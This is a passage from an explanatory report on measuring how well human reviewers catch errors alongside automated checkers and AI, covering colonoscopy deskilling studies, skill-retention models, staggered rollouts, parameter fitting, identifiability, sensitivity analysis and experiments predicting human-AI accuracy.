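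The evidence is thinner for beginners than for experts. According to Gan and Gan, an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI assistance can affect how people learn a programming library, and that the outcome depends on how they use the AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Less experienced doctors detected more adenomas while they used AI, but how well they would later do without it is unknown. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

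In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they used AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. A change in who did the examinations can explain most of the rise from the first phase to the last, which might otherwise suggest that the doctors learned from AI. Three doctors with fairly low rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the average would still have risen to 35.8%. The study's statistical model, which accounts for who did each examination, showed almost no difference between the first phase and the last.

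### What the model implies about a strong checker

Gan and Gan apply their model to an organization whose reviewers work with an automated checker. Practice takes time from faster automated work, so the organization keeps only the amount of practice that minimises its total costs, including the harm from missed errors. In their numerical illustration, people lose 15% of their skill per period and have a false-alarm rate of 5%. The checker fails after working well for a long time.

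| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A strong checker leaves few errors for people to catch, so extra human skill prevents less harm, and practice is no longer worthwhile even when the organization accounts for the risk that the checker will fail. With those failures included, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. With the strong checker, though, the misses are concentrated in the periods when the checker is down.

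All these percentages come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan call "illustrative, not estimated". The 21.5% figure depends on the assumed retention rate, the costs of practice and training, and how often the checker fails. The direction of the effect is more certain, because they prove it for a simpler two-period version of the model. The proof assumes that a better checker reduces the value of extra human skill. If experts get more out of a good checker than beginners do, a better checker could make skill more valuable.

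The model also shows why the retention rate, q, matters to an organization that plans to retrain people after a failure. Suppose staff need a skill of at least 1, and training that begins when the checker fails takes four periods to help. Before it helps, their skill is multiplied by q three times, so they must start with at least 1/q³. That is 1.37 if q = 0.9 and 2.92 if q = 0.7.

### Why one small study can't measure the retention rate

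Gan and Gan propose testing the same people repeatedly without the checker and recording what they practise between tests. They would then estimate q and the benefit of practice with a regression, which finds the equation that best predicts each score from the previous score and the practice records. The records must show what people actually did. After the US regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, auditors found that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

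The main difficulty is that skill changes little between tests compared with the error in each test. The organization with the medium checker has a skill of 2.46, measured as squared d', and would lose 15% of it, or 0.37, in one period without practice. A test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases has a standard error of about 0.8. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 1.1, three times the loss to be detected.

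For an 80% chance of detecting the loss of 0.37, each test would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 clean cases. After a longer wait of six periods without practice, the loss would be 1.53, and about 320 cases of each kind would be enough. An organization could also combine results from smaller tests of many teams, but this would estimate only the average loss, and some teams might lose skill much faster than others.

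Noisy scores also bias the estimate of q. Some teams do well on the first test partly through luck, and they tend to score lower on the second even if their skill hasn't changed. The regression treats this as loss of skill. If V is the variance of true skill between teams and E is the variance of the test error, the estimate will be close to

q × V / (V + E).

If the true q is 0.85, V = 1 and E = 0.64 (a standard error of 0.8), the estimate is 0.52. A modeller who used that estimate would conclude that people lose half their skill in about one period, when it actually takes more than four. Adding teams makes the estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.85.

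To remove the bias, Gan and Gan split the cases in the first test into two halves, A and B, and score them separately. A team that was lucky on A was no more likely than any other to be lucky on B, so whatever the two scores have in common reflects skill. If practice is the same for every team, the retention rate is

q = cov(later score, B) / cov(A, B),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two scores vary together. If the tests are k periods apart, the result is qᵏ.

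This correction accounts for luck in the tests but not for differences in who practises. If the most motivated reviewers practise more and would have improved anyway, the regression overestimates the effect of practice. An experiment can avoid this by randomly assigning who gets the AI and who gets extra practice.

### A staggered rollout

Gan and Gan suggest introducing the AI tool to teams at different times, in random order. All teams take tests without the tool before the first team gets it and at regular intervals afterwards. In the example below, the tests are three months apart, and a new group starts using the tool right after each test until all four have it. The numbers are months of use.

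| | First test | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Group C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Group D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

At month 9, researchers can compare groups that have used the tool for nine, six, three and zero months. All four take the test in the same season, so a seasonal dip or a change in national policy should affect them equally. The Polish centres all introduced AI within 19 days of each other, which made this comparison impossible.

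The design can also show the shape of the decline. Suppose the groups were colonoscopy centres that all started with a detection rate of 28.4%. If AI caused a single drop, in month 9 group D would still be at 28.4% and the other three would be at 22.4%. If it caused an exponential decline towards zero, group C would be at 22.4%, group B at about 18% and group A at about 14%. If AI had no effect and the patients had changed, all four rates would have fallen together. Telling 14% from 22.4% takes about 320 unaided examinations in each group, or more if results differ between doctors.

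Health services can do this on a large scale. The US Veterans Health Administration couldn't afford AI devices for all its hospitals, so it chose at random which would get them, according to the trial's listing on MedPath. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 others. These figures show the benefit of having AI available. To also measure what doctors can do without it, the hospitals could have switched the devices off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did.

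A staggered rollout can show that AI caused a decline in scores, but not whether people lost skill or made less effort. Gan and Gan therefore propose also randomizing which teams get training to replace the practice they have lost. If scores hold steady in those teams but fall in the others, lack of practice is probably the cause. If scores hold steady in all teams even though they practise less, people may lose skill at that task only slowly.

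Researchers could also switch the tool off for several weeks at the end of the study and test participants throughout. If participants had only been paying less attention, their scores could recover within days, while a lost skill should return gradually with practice. Pedersen and colleagues removed the AI, but they report one average for the whole period afterwards, which would hide a dip in the first few weeks.

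## Fitting several unknown numbers at once

A test with planted errors measures a detection rate directly, but a simulation may also need to represent why reviewers miss errors. They may be tired, lack skill or never have seen the relevant information, and each cause has its own parameter. Modellers often set these parameters by fitting, which means trying different values until the model's output matches the data. Very different values can match the data equally well and lead to opposite decisions, so a close match does not show that the values are right.

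### Attention and skill

Suppose a reviewer catches an error only if they are paying attention when it comes up and also have the skill to recognise it. If the two are independent,

detection rate = attention × skill.

If a team catches 54% of planted errors, an attention of 0.9 and a skill of 0.6 would explain this exactly, but so would an attention of 0.6 and a skill of 0.9, or any other pair with a product of 0.54. These pairs can predict different catch rates once the employer changes something that affects attention or skill.

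| | Attention 0.9, skill 0.6 | Attention 0.6, skill 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate now | 54% | 54% |
| With rest breaks that restore full attention | 60% | 90% |
| With training that makes skill perfect | 90% | 60% |

Planting more errors under the same conditions would make the 54% estimate more precise without favouring either pair. This is a problem of **identifiability**, which is whether the available data can tell different parameter values apart. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural identifiability, which concerns ideal data, from practical identifiability, which concerns the limited and noisy data that researchers have. Attention and skill are not even structurally identifiable if the overall detection rate is the only measurement.

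Testing the reviewers right after a break would separate the two pairs. If the break restores full attention, their detection rate at that point equals their skill. With 20 planted errors, the reviewers should catch about 12 if their skill is 0.6 and about 18 if it is 0.9. A modeller who concludes that skill is 0.9 when they catch at least 16, and 0.6 otherwise, will be wrong about 5% of the time whichever value is true.

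The modeller could also plant errors so obvious that anyone paying attention would notice them. The share that reviewers catch is an estimate of attention. Running both tests provides a check, because the two results should multiply to about 54%. If they don't, the break may not have restored full attention, or the formula may be wrong.

### Why daily totals are not enough

The same problem affects fatigue. In the break-even example, where a reviewer checks 200 items in random order, the share of errors caught over the day equals the detection rate when fresh minus the loss per 100 items. A daily result of 65% therefore fits both of these reviewers:

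| | Tires quickly | Tires slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate when fresh | 90% | 70% |
| Loss per 100 items | 25 points | 5 points |
| Errors caught, all 200 items checked | 65% | 65% |
| Errors caught, only the riskiest 100 checked | 70% | 61% |
| Detection rate in the first 100 items | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Detection rate in the last 100 items | 52.5% | 62.5% |

The first reviewer should check only the riskiest half, and the second should check everything. Daily totals can't distinguish the two reviewers, however many days the employer records, but splitting the same records at the middle of the day can.

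In *Small increases in agent-based model complexity can result in large increases*, Srikrishnan and Keller (2018) studied how much data an agent-based model needs. They ran a model with known parameters, treated its output as real data, and tried to recover the parameters from it. In their model, residents of a town on a river abandon homes that flood often, and new residents sometimes move into the empty ones. The simple version has three parameters. A second version adds a fourth, which makes residents more likely to leave if neighbouring homes are empty. They generated the data with the four-parameter version, for 25, 50 or 100 homes over 10, 25 or 50 years.

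Twenty-five homes were too few to estimate the four parameters precisely, even with 50 years of records, and adding homes generally helped more than adding years. The three-parameter model needed less data, but it was wrong because it left out the influence of neighbours. As a result, it overestimated people's response to floods and then predicted too many empty homes in later years. Even in the correct model, a weaker response to floods could compensate for a stronger response to neighbours (the two estimates had a correlation of −0.66).

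The level of detail in the records mattered as much as their length. With records for each of at least 50 homes, the data clearly favoured the correct model. When Srikrishnan and Keller used only the total number of empty homes each year, they found practically no evidence for the correct model over the wrong one, and their estimate of people's response to floods stayed close to the range assumed at the start.

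A company that records only how many errors its team misses each week has a similar problem. Suppose reviewers become more lenient when they are overloaded and also when their colleagues are lenient. Both effects would raise the weekly total in busy periods, so separating them would probably require records for each reviewer. But the flood study doesn't show how many reviewers' records would be enough, because the number depends on the model and on how much chance affects the data.

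Even two parameters can be hard to fit. Borile and colleagues examined a model in which people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. One parameter sets how close the opinions must be, and the other sets how far they then move. The researchers assumed a complete record of who met whom and whether each meeting had any effect. For some true values of the parameters, the fit still had several separate peaks, so a program searching for the best values could stop at the wrong one. Even when the researchers knew the first parameter and fitted only the second, their estimate was too high on average.

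Combining different kinds of data can narrow the range of parameter values that fit. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) describes a model of how stripes form on fish. Patterns from normal fish at the end of the simulation gave a narrow range for one of two parameters but a broad range for the other. Patterns from mutant fish gave different ranges, and the values that fitted several kinds of pattern covered a much smaller area, which still included the true values. The tests of reviewers after a break and with obvious errors serve the same purpose.

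Modellers can look for such problems before collecting data by generating artificial data with known parameter values and checking whether the planned analysis recovers them. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports such a test for a model of individual decisions. The analysis recovered the parameters well unless people turned their judgments into actions with a lot of randomness. Reviewers who often click the wrong button could make parameters hard to recover in the same way.

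### Keeping the values that match

If a model has two parameters and a simple formula, algebra can give all the parameter values that match the data. For larger models, researchers often use **approximate Bayesian computation**, which finds them by trial and error. Suppose reviewers saw 200 planted errors in the first half of the day and caught 155, then saw 200 in the second half and caught 105. The modeller wants to know the reviewers' detection rate when fresh and how much it falls per 100 items.

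1. Choose a starting range for each parameter. Here it is 50% to 100% for the rate when fresh and 0 to 40 points for the loss, with all values equally likely.
2. Draw one value for each parameter at random.
3. Run the model with these values to get simulated counts of caught errors.
4. Compare the simulated counts with the real ones, and keep the two values only if the counts are close.
5. Repeat many times.

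Suppose the modeller makes 100,000 draws and compares only the daily total, keeping every draw whose total is within four errors of the real 260. About 4,000 draws remain, with losses from 0 to about 35 points. That is nearly the whole starting range, so the total provides almost no information about fatigue. If the modeller instead requires each half of the day to match within two errors, only about 300 draws remain, but 95% of them have a loss between about 16 and 34 points. In nearly all of these draws, checking only the riskiest half is the better policy.

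If the model is right and the starting ranges were reasonable, there is about a 95% probability that the loss is between 16 and 34. If detection doesn't fall in a straight line, the true average loss could be outside that range. The range also depends on how closely the modeller requires the simulation to match the data. McCulloch, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Agent-Based Models using Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, explain that a very strict limit on the mismatch rejects nearly every draw, while a loose one can bias the result. Readers also need to see the starting range, because a final range that is almost as wide shows that the data added little.

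The reviewer model runs fast enough for 100,000 draws. Larger models can take minutes or hours per run, and Malleson, Birkin and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Based Modelling for Urban Analytics*, write that evaluating one with a million runs "is not uncommon". *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models* (2025) warns that approximate Bayesian computation can require too much computation if researchers have to repeat it for many places or policies. One solution is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the slow model. Kimpton, Challenor and Salter (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Agent Based Models*, demonstrate this with a simple model of wolves and sheep.

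**History matching** saves runs by ruling out bad values instead of looking for the best ones. McCulloch and colleagues calculate an implausibility score for each set of values,

(observed result − simulated result)² / (V_o + V_s + V_m),

where V_o is the variance of the observation, V_s is the variance between runs with the same values, and V_m allows for flaws in the model itself. They discard values with a score of 3 or more, then draw new ones from the region that remains and repeat until it stops shrinking.

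In the reviewer example, a catch rate of 90% when fresh and a loss of 5 points predict that reviewers catch 85% of errors over the day, 20 points more than the observed 65%. The observation and the simulation have variances of about 6 and 3 (in squared percentage points), and the modeller might allow 9 for flaws in the model. The score is then 400 / 18, or about 22, so the modeller rules out these values. A fresh rate of 75% with the same loss predicts 70% and scores about 1.2, so the modeller keeps it.

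History matching excludes values that don't fit the data, but it doesn't show which of the remaining values are more probable. McCulloch and colleagues therefore use the remaining values as the starting range for approximate Bayesian computation. For a model of birds searching for territories, the two methods together took 3,185 runs, whereas an earlier study had needed more than 11,000 with approximate Bayesian computation alone. History matching narrowed the chance of surviving a search to between 0.961 and 0.993, but didn't narrow the chance of starting one, which stayed between 0 and 0.5.

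Neither method can make up for uninformative data. McCulloch and colleagues also tried to recover two parameters of Sugarscape, a simple model of agents looking for food, from the number of agents that survived. The true values were 4 for the agents' maximum food needs and 6 for the maximum distance they could see. The best fit was 4 and 7, and the true pair fit almost as well.

Sometimes history matching rules out every value. In the weighted-average model of Di Santi and Florida, for example, this would have happened if a team had reliably beaten both its people and its AI, and the modeller would then have known that the formula had to change.

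### A good fit with the wrong model

However, a wrong model often fits well. Suppose reviewers can't see one error in ten because their screen doesn't show the relevant information. Their attention is 0.75 and their skill is 0.8, so they catch 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 54% of errors. A modeller who doesn't know about the invisible errors tests the reviewers after a break, when their attention is 1, finds that they catch 72%, and takes 0.72 to be their skill. A test with obvious, visible errors gives an attention of 0.75. The modeller's model then predicts a catch rate of 0.75 × 0.72 = 54%, which matches the real rate even though the skill value is wrong.

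These two estimates multiply to 54%, so the model passes the check described earlier. But it underestimates the reviewers' skill and predicts that perfect training would raise detection to 75%, when training could raise it to at most 67.5%. To find the mistake, the modeller would have to check whether the screen had shown what reviewers needed to catch each planted error.

**Model discrepancy** is the difference between reality and the model's output that would remain even if every parameter had its true value. It comes from structural errors, such as the missing third factor. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, show that modellers who ignore it can get wrong and overconfident estimates.

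*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) presents the example of a machine that turns effort into work. At very low effort it produces 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction reduces this as effort rises. A modeller leaves out friction and fits a straight line to measurements at effort levels between 0.1 and 4. With 11 measurements, the estimated slope is 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571, with a standard error of 0.012. Unlimited data would give 0.565 with no uncertainty, which is still below the true value of 0.65.

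Measurements at effort levels between 2 and 6 give 0.529 instead. If a parameter that should be constant changes with the measurement conditions, the model is probably missing something. A modeller could test a fatigue model for this by fitting it separately to quiet and busy days and checking whether the loss per 100 items stays the same.

A more ambitious remedy is to add an unknown correction curve to the model and estimate it along with the parameters. For the machine, this gives good predictions at effort levels within the range of the data, but not far beyond it. The correction also creates a new identifiability problem, because for any value of the machine's efficiency, some correction curve makes the total fit perfectly. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true value only when they included realistic knowledge about the correction. O'Hagan, for instance, required the correction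 to be zero at zero effort and to grow more negative as effort rises.

The same limit applies to reviewers. With a correction curve, records of people who check between 50 and 200 items a day could support a good prediction for 150, but they would be a poor basis for predicting 400 unless the modeller knew from other evidence how fatigue changes above 200.

In history matching, the term V_m is supposed to allow for model discrepancy, but it is hard to estimate. McCulloch and colleagues calculate it from how much the model's error varies between parameter values. If the model's output is 10 points too low at every parameter value, that shared error doesn't affect the variation, so their method can miss the most harmful kind of flaw.

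Malleson and colleagues describe a simulation of daily movement in the English town of Otley that produced far fewer pedestrians than sensors had counted. The simulated population consisted only of commuters, and adding retired people brought the numbers closer to the data. If the modellers had instead made each commuter walk more, they might also have matched the counts, but the simulation would have misrepresented how commuters behave.

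### Individuals, groups and averages

The examples so far have treated all members of a team as alike. A modeller can fit one set of parameters for everyone, a separate set for each person, or one set for each group of similar people. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) compared all three approaches in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, using data from 51 people who supervised simulated robots.

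The robots searched an area for 30 survivors. Participants could spread them out to search faster or bring them closer together to detect survivors more reliably, while also doing subtraction problems. Participants reported whenever their trust in the robots rose or fell. If they went 45 seconds without reporting a change, the program paused to ask them. Each participant did two full sessions. Williams and colleagues fitted the models to the first session and used them to predict trust during the second.

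In their model, a person's next level of trust depends on their current trust and on how many survivors the robots have found recently compared with the robots' longer-term average. Trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. After fitting each person separately, the researchers sorted people into three groups, calling 59.2% of participants ambivalent, 32.6% pessimistic and 8.2% optimistic. Pessimists lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, while optimists did the reverse. These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and only 4 people out of 49, so the researchers probably left out two participants.

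The parameters fitted to everyone at once were close to those of the ambivalent majority and described the others badly. The parameter linking performance to trust when the robots did worse than usual was about 24 for the ambivalent group and 202 for the optimists. For the pessimists it was −2.7, which would mean that they trusted the robots more the worse the robots did. This is hard to believe and may mean that the data didn't identify the parameter well.

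Williams and colleagues compared the models by their error for the participant they predicted worst. This error was larger for the pooled model than for the individual models, and smallest for the models for the pessimists and optimists. The researchers attribute the group models' advantage over the individual models to overfitting, in which an individual model fits quirks of one session that don't recur in the next. This is plausible, but the comparison favours small groups, because the largest error among four people is likely to be smaller than the largest among 51. Comparing each model's average error for the same people would have been fairer.

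The study measured trust, not how many errors people caught, so a modeller can't take a detection rate from it. But an average can mislead about fatigue in the same way. In the break-even example, suppose half the reviewers don't tire and the other half lose 30 points per 100 items. The average loss is 15 points, just above the break-even value of 14.5, so under a model of the average reviewer, everyone should check only the riskiest half of the items. The team then catches 65.25% of errors. If only the reviewers who tire check the riskiest half and the others check everything, the team catches 69.25%.

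The opposite mistake is to rely on each person's own results when there are very few of them. A compromise is to fit a hierarchical model, in which people differ but come from a common population, and each person's estimate is moved towards the average. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them, and one reviewer catches only 5 of 10 planted errors. The variance between reviewers is 100 squared points, and the variance due to chance in a test with 10 errors is about 160. The estimate should keep 100 / 260, or 38%, of the 30-point gap between this reviewer's result and the average, which puts the reviewer at about 68%. With 100 planted errors, it would keep 86% of the gap.

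### What to measure first

Few organizations can measure every parameter, so most have to choose which ones to measure. **Sensitivity analysis** measures how much each uncertain input affects a model's output. Changing one input at a time is the simplest method, but it misses trade-offs like the one between floods and neighbours. A better method varies all the inputs together and calculates the share of the output's variance that comes from each input alone, known as its first-order Sobol index.

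CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London that influenced British policy early in the COVID-19 pandemic, is a large-scale example. In 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland examined how uncertainty about its inputs affected its predictions of deaths. The program had 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant to COVID-19. With advice from CovidSim's developers, the researchers varied 60 in exploratory runs, then kept the 19 that seemed to matter most. They ran the program about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

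Three of CovidSim's parameters accounted for roughly half of the variance in total deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. These were the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. Measuring these three would have done more to make CovidSim's predictions precise than refining hundreds of others.

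This ranking depends on which inputs the researchers varied and how widely. They fixed the basic reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start) at 2.4 in one scenario and 2.6 in the other, so it couldn't contribute any variance. A wider range for any input would have raised its share. The range of predictions also didn't cover the recorded deaths well in either scenario, partly because the simulated epidemic started too late. Better measurements of the three parameters alone wouldn't have corrected that.

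An input can also have a large effect on the output and none on the decision. **Value of information** analysis therefore calculates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned an input before choosing. Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research*, explain the method for models of public health. For a single input,

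value of learning it = average result if one learns it and then decides − result expected from the best decision now.

The employer is again choosing between checking all 200 items and checking only the riskiest 100. The employer doesn't know three of the inputs, each of which has two equally likely values. The last column shows how many more percentage points of errors the team would catch, on average, if the employer learned the value of that input before choosing.

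| Unknown input | Possible values | Share of variance in errors caught, with all items checked | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per 100 items | 5 or 25 points | 50% | 2.6 points |
| Share of errors in the riskiest half | 85% or 95% | 0% | 1.7 points |
| Detection rate when fresh | 70% or 90% | 50% | 0.4 points |

Without further information, the employer does very slightly better by having only the riskiest half checked, which catches 65.25% of errors on average. If the employer learns that the loss is 5 points, they have everything checked and the team catches 75%. If the loss is 25 points, they stay with the riskiest half and the team catches 60.75%. These average 67.9%, an improvement of 2.6 points, or 26 more errors caught a year in a queue with 1,000 errors a year.

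The detection rate when fresh affects the number of errors caught as much as the loss from fatigue does, but it raises or lowers that number under both policies together, so learning it rarely changes the choice. Once the employer knows the loss, the same policy is better whatever the values of the other two inputs, so the employer should measure the loss first and need not measure the others.

Johnson and colleagues recommend giving an input a generously wide range if there are no data on it. If learning the input's true value would still be of little use, it is safe to leave it unmeasured. When a model is meant to estimate a number rather than choose between policies, they measure the value of learning an input by how much it is expected to reduce the variance of the estimate. Dividing this reduction by the total variance gives the same share that is calculated in sensitivity analysis.

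Real studies provide imperfect information, so they are worth less than the figures in the table. *Value of Information* (2017) defines the expected value of sample information as the improvement expected from a data set of a particular design. In this example, a fatigue study that gave the right answer 90% of the time would be worth 2.1 points instead of 2.6. The employer could compare this with the cost of the study and with the value of a larger, more reliable one.

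Johnson and colleagues emphasise that these values also depend on the structure of the model. If reviewers took a break after 100 items and recovered fully, checking everything would catch more errors however quickly they tired. Measuring fatigue would then have no value for this decision, and the employer would do better to find out whether a break has that effect.

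## Testing the model on results it was not fitted to

In the fitting example, reviewers caught 155 of 200 planted errors in the first half of the day and 105 of 200 in the second. A straight-line fatigue model reproduces both results exactly if reviewers catch 90% of errors when fresh and their detection rate falls by 25 percentage points per 100 items reviewed. Because a line with two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results, this match is hardly evidence for the model, which must be validated against other results.

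Many modellers skip this test. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion*, reviewed 43 simulations of how new products and practices spread, all of which used real data. In all six that represent farmers calculating the best plan for their land, the researchers checked the model against the same data they had used to calibrate it.

### How much fitted data can count

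Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that, under the standard rules of probability, the same data can properly be used both to calibrate a model and to confirm it, though climate scientists often say it can't.

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors in the morning, and a modeller plants 20 errors in the afternoon. In one model, reviewers don't tire, so the afternoon rate is also 80%. In a second model, they do tire, and the afternoon rate is 70%, 60% or 50%, each equally likely. The reviewers catch 12 of the 20.

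| Model | Afternoon rate | Probability of exactly 12 catches |
|---|---|---|
| No fatigue | 80% | 2.2% |
| Fatigue | 70% | 11.4% |
| Fatigue | 60% | 18.0% |
| Fatigue | 50% | 12.0% |

The result helps calibrate the fatigue model. If that model is true, the probability that the rate is 60% rises from 33% to 43%. The result also supports the fatigue model over its rival by a likelihood ratio of about 6, because 12 catches has an average probability of 13.8% under the fatigue model and a probability of 2.2% under the rival.

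The result supports the fatigue model less strongly than its best fit suggests, though. Setting the afternoon rate to 60% and comparing 18.0% with 2.2% would give a ratio of 8. Averaging over all the rates the model allows gives a lower ratio because some of them fit less well, and the reduction is larger for a more flexible model. If the fatigue model had allowed every afternoon rate from 0% to 100% equally, each number of catches from 0 to 20 would have had a probability of 1/21, and the ratio would have been about 2.

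Steele and Werndl agree that it is wrong to use the same evidence twice. Someone who started with even odds should give the fatigue model odds of about 6 to 1. If they then treated the 12 catches as new evidence for the calibrated model, they would get about 40 to 1. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich guest because of an earring found at the crime scene, and then becomes more suspicious because of the same earring.

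Their argument is sound, but it requires a starting probability for every parameter value in every model under comparison. Modellers of oversight rarely have good grounds for these probabilities, so holding some data back is usually easier to defend. A common way to do this is cross-validation, in which the modeller fits the model to part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats with different parts. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, call the ban on double use too crude, but in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) they accept that cross-validation supports part of the reasoning behind the ban.

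Steele and Werndl point out that if the future doesn't depend on the past, past data can't distinguish between models of the future, whether or not the models were fitted to those data. This problem can arise in simulations of oversight whenever an employer changes how people work.

### Three grades of prediction

A model can match results in three ways, which provide very different evidence.

| What the model does | Example | What has to be true |
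|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the data used to fit it | It returns the 155 and 105 catches | The formula can take the right shape |
| Predicts new cases under the same arrangement | It predicts next month's catches with the same queue and hours | The fitted values also hold for new days and new errors |
| Predicts the effect of a changed arrangement | It predicts the catches after the employer shortens the queue | People also respond to the change as the model assumes |

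A policy simulation is meant to predict the effect of changing an arrangement. The fitted fatigue model, for example, predicts that checking only the riskiest 100 of the 200 items would raise the share of errors caught from 65% to 70%. This assumes that reviewers treat each item as they did before. They might take more time over a shorter queue, or check less carefully because they think the program has already done the hard part. The model could be wrong about the effect of the shorter queue even if it accurately predicts next month's catches with the old one.

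### Operators with several vehicles

Engineers wanted one person to supervise several drones or robots, much as a developer may now supervise several coding agents. Because trials with real operators are slow and expensive, the engineers recorded operators at work, built simulations from the records, and used the simulations to predict how other arrangements would perform.

Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, did this with people who directed simulated vehicles in a search and rescue mission. At each moment, a log records which vehicle the operator is dealing with and what state every vehicle is in. The team used such logs to collect examples of four things:

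- what a vehicle does while the operator attends to it
- what it does when left alone
- how long the operator takes to turn to another vehicle
- which vehicle the operator chooses

The simulation draws from these examples, favouring those recorded in a similar situation and at a similar point in the mission. It doesn't need an assumed fatigue curve, because the late examples will already include any slowdown that occurs late in a mission.

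To predict a changed arrangement, a modeller replaces some of the recorded examples and keeps the rest. Suppose a vehicle runs for 8 minutes on its own and then needs 2 minutes of attention. One operator can look after at most 10 / 2 = 5 vehicles. If better software lets the vehicle run for 16 minutes, the limit seems to rise to 18 / 2 = 9. But an operator who has been away for 16 minutes may need longer to work out what is going on. If each vehicle then needs 3 minutes of attention, the limit is 19 / 3, or six vehicles. The modeller can't tell from the old records how much attention each vehicle will need.

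Crandall and colleagues compared their predictions for a changed interface and changed vehicle autonomy with observed results, and concluded that models of this kind can predict such effects. Their model includes workload and trust only through the recorded behaviour, so its predictions could be wrong if a new arrangement changed either of them a lot. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) modelled workload directly by making the simulated operator's attention depend on how busy the operator is. *A discrete event simulation model for unstructured supervisory control of unmanned vehicles*, an MIT thesis, extended the approach to teams of operators and validated it with data from an experiment with people.

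These simulations model attention more realistically than Turan's because they use records of what operators did. However, they mainly show how long vehicles wait and how well the mission goes. Someone simulating the review of AI output would still have to measure how often reviewers recognise an error when they look at it.

### Five designs predicted from one curve

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) report a demanding test of this kind in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They measured how people responded to AI under one arrangement, used the results to predict accuracy under others, and then checked the predictions by trying those arrangements with new participants.

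In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people from an online panel each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web and received 35 cents for each correct answer.

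The team used these answers to estimate V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly when the AI gives it a probability x of being true. V was 62% at x = 0.5, where the AI is no help. Someone who always follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Participants did worse than this whenever x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so they gave confident AI predictions too little weight.

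Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and only slightly to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. They estimate that correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting the distrust by 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when x was 0.5.

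The researchers then used V to choose the designs for the second stage and predict their results. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five designs.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals from the AI | 73.2% | 72.5% |
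| People decide everything and see only the overall share of true statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest and see only the average probability for those cases | 74.8% | 74.7% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The first row uses the design from stage one, so it tests only whether the result holds for new people. The other four rows test predictions about a changed arrangement.

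In the three-signal design, for example, the AI's probabilities fall into three bands, and participants see only the average for the band. The published averages imply roughly the shares in the second column.

| AI's probability | Share of statements | Signal shown | People right, according to V | Right if one follows the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 13% | 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 40% to 68% | 34% | 57% | 64% | 57% |
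| Above 68% | 53% | 81% | 79% | 81% |

The predicted accuracy is the average of the fourth column, weighted by the shares:

0.13 × 73% + 0.34 × 64% + 0.53 × 79% ≈ 73.1%.

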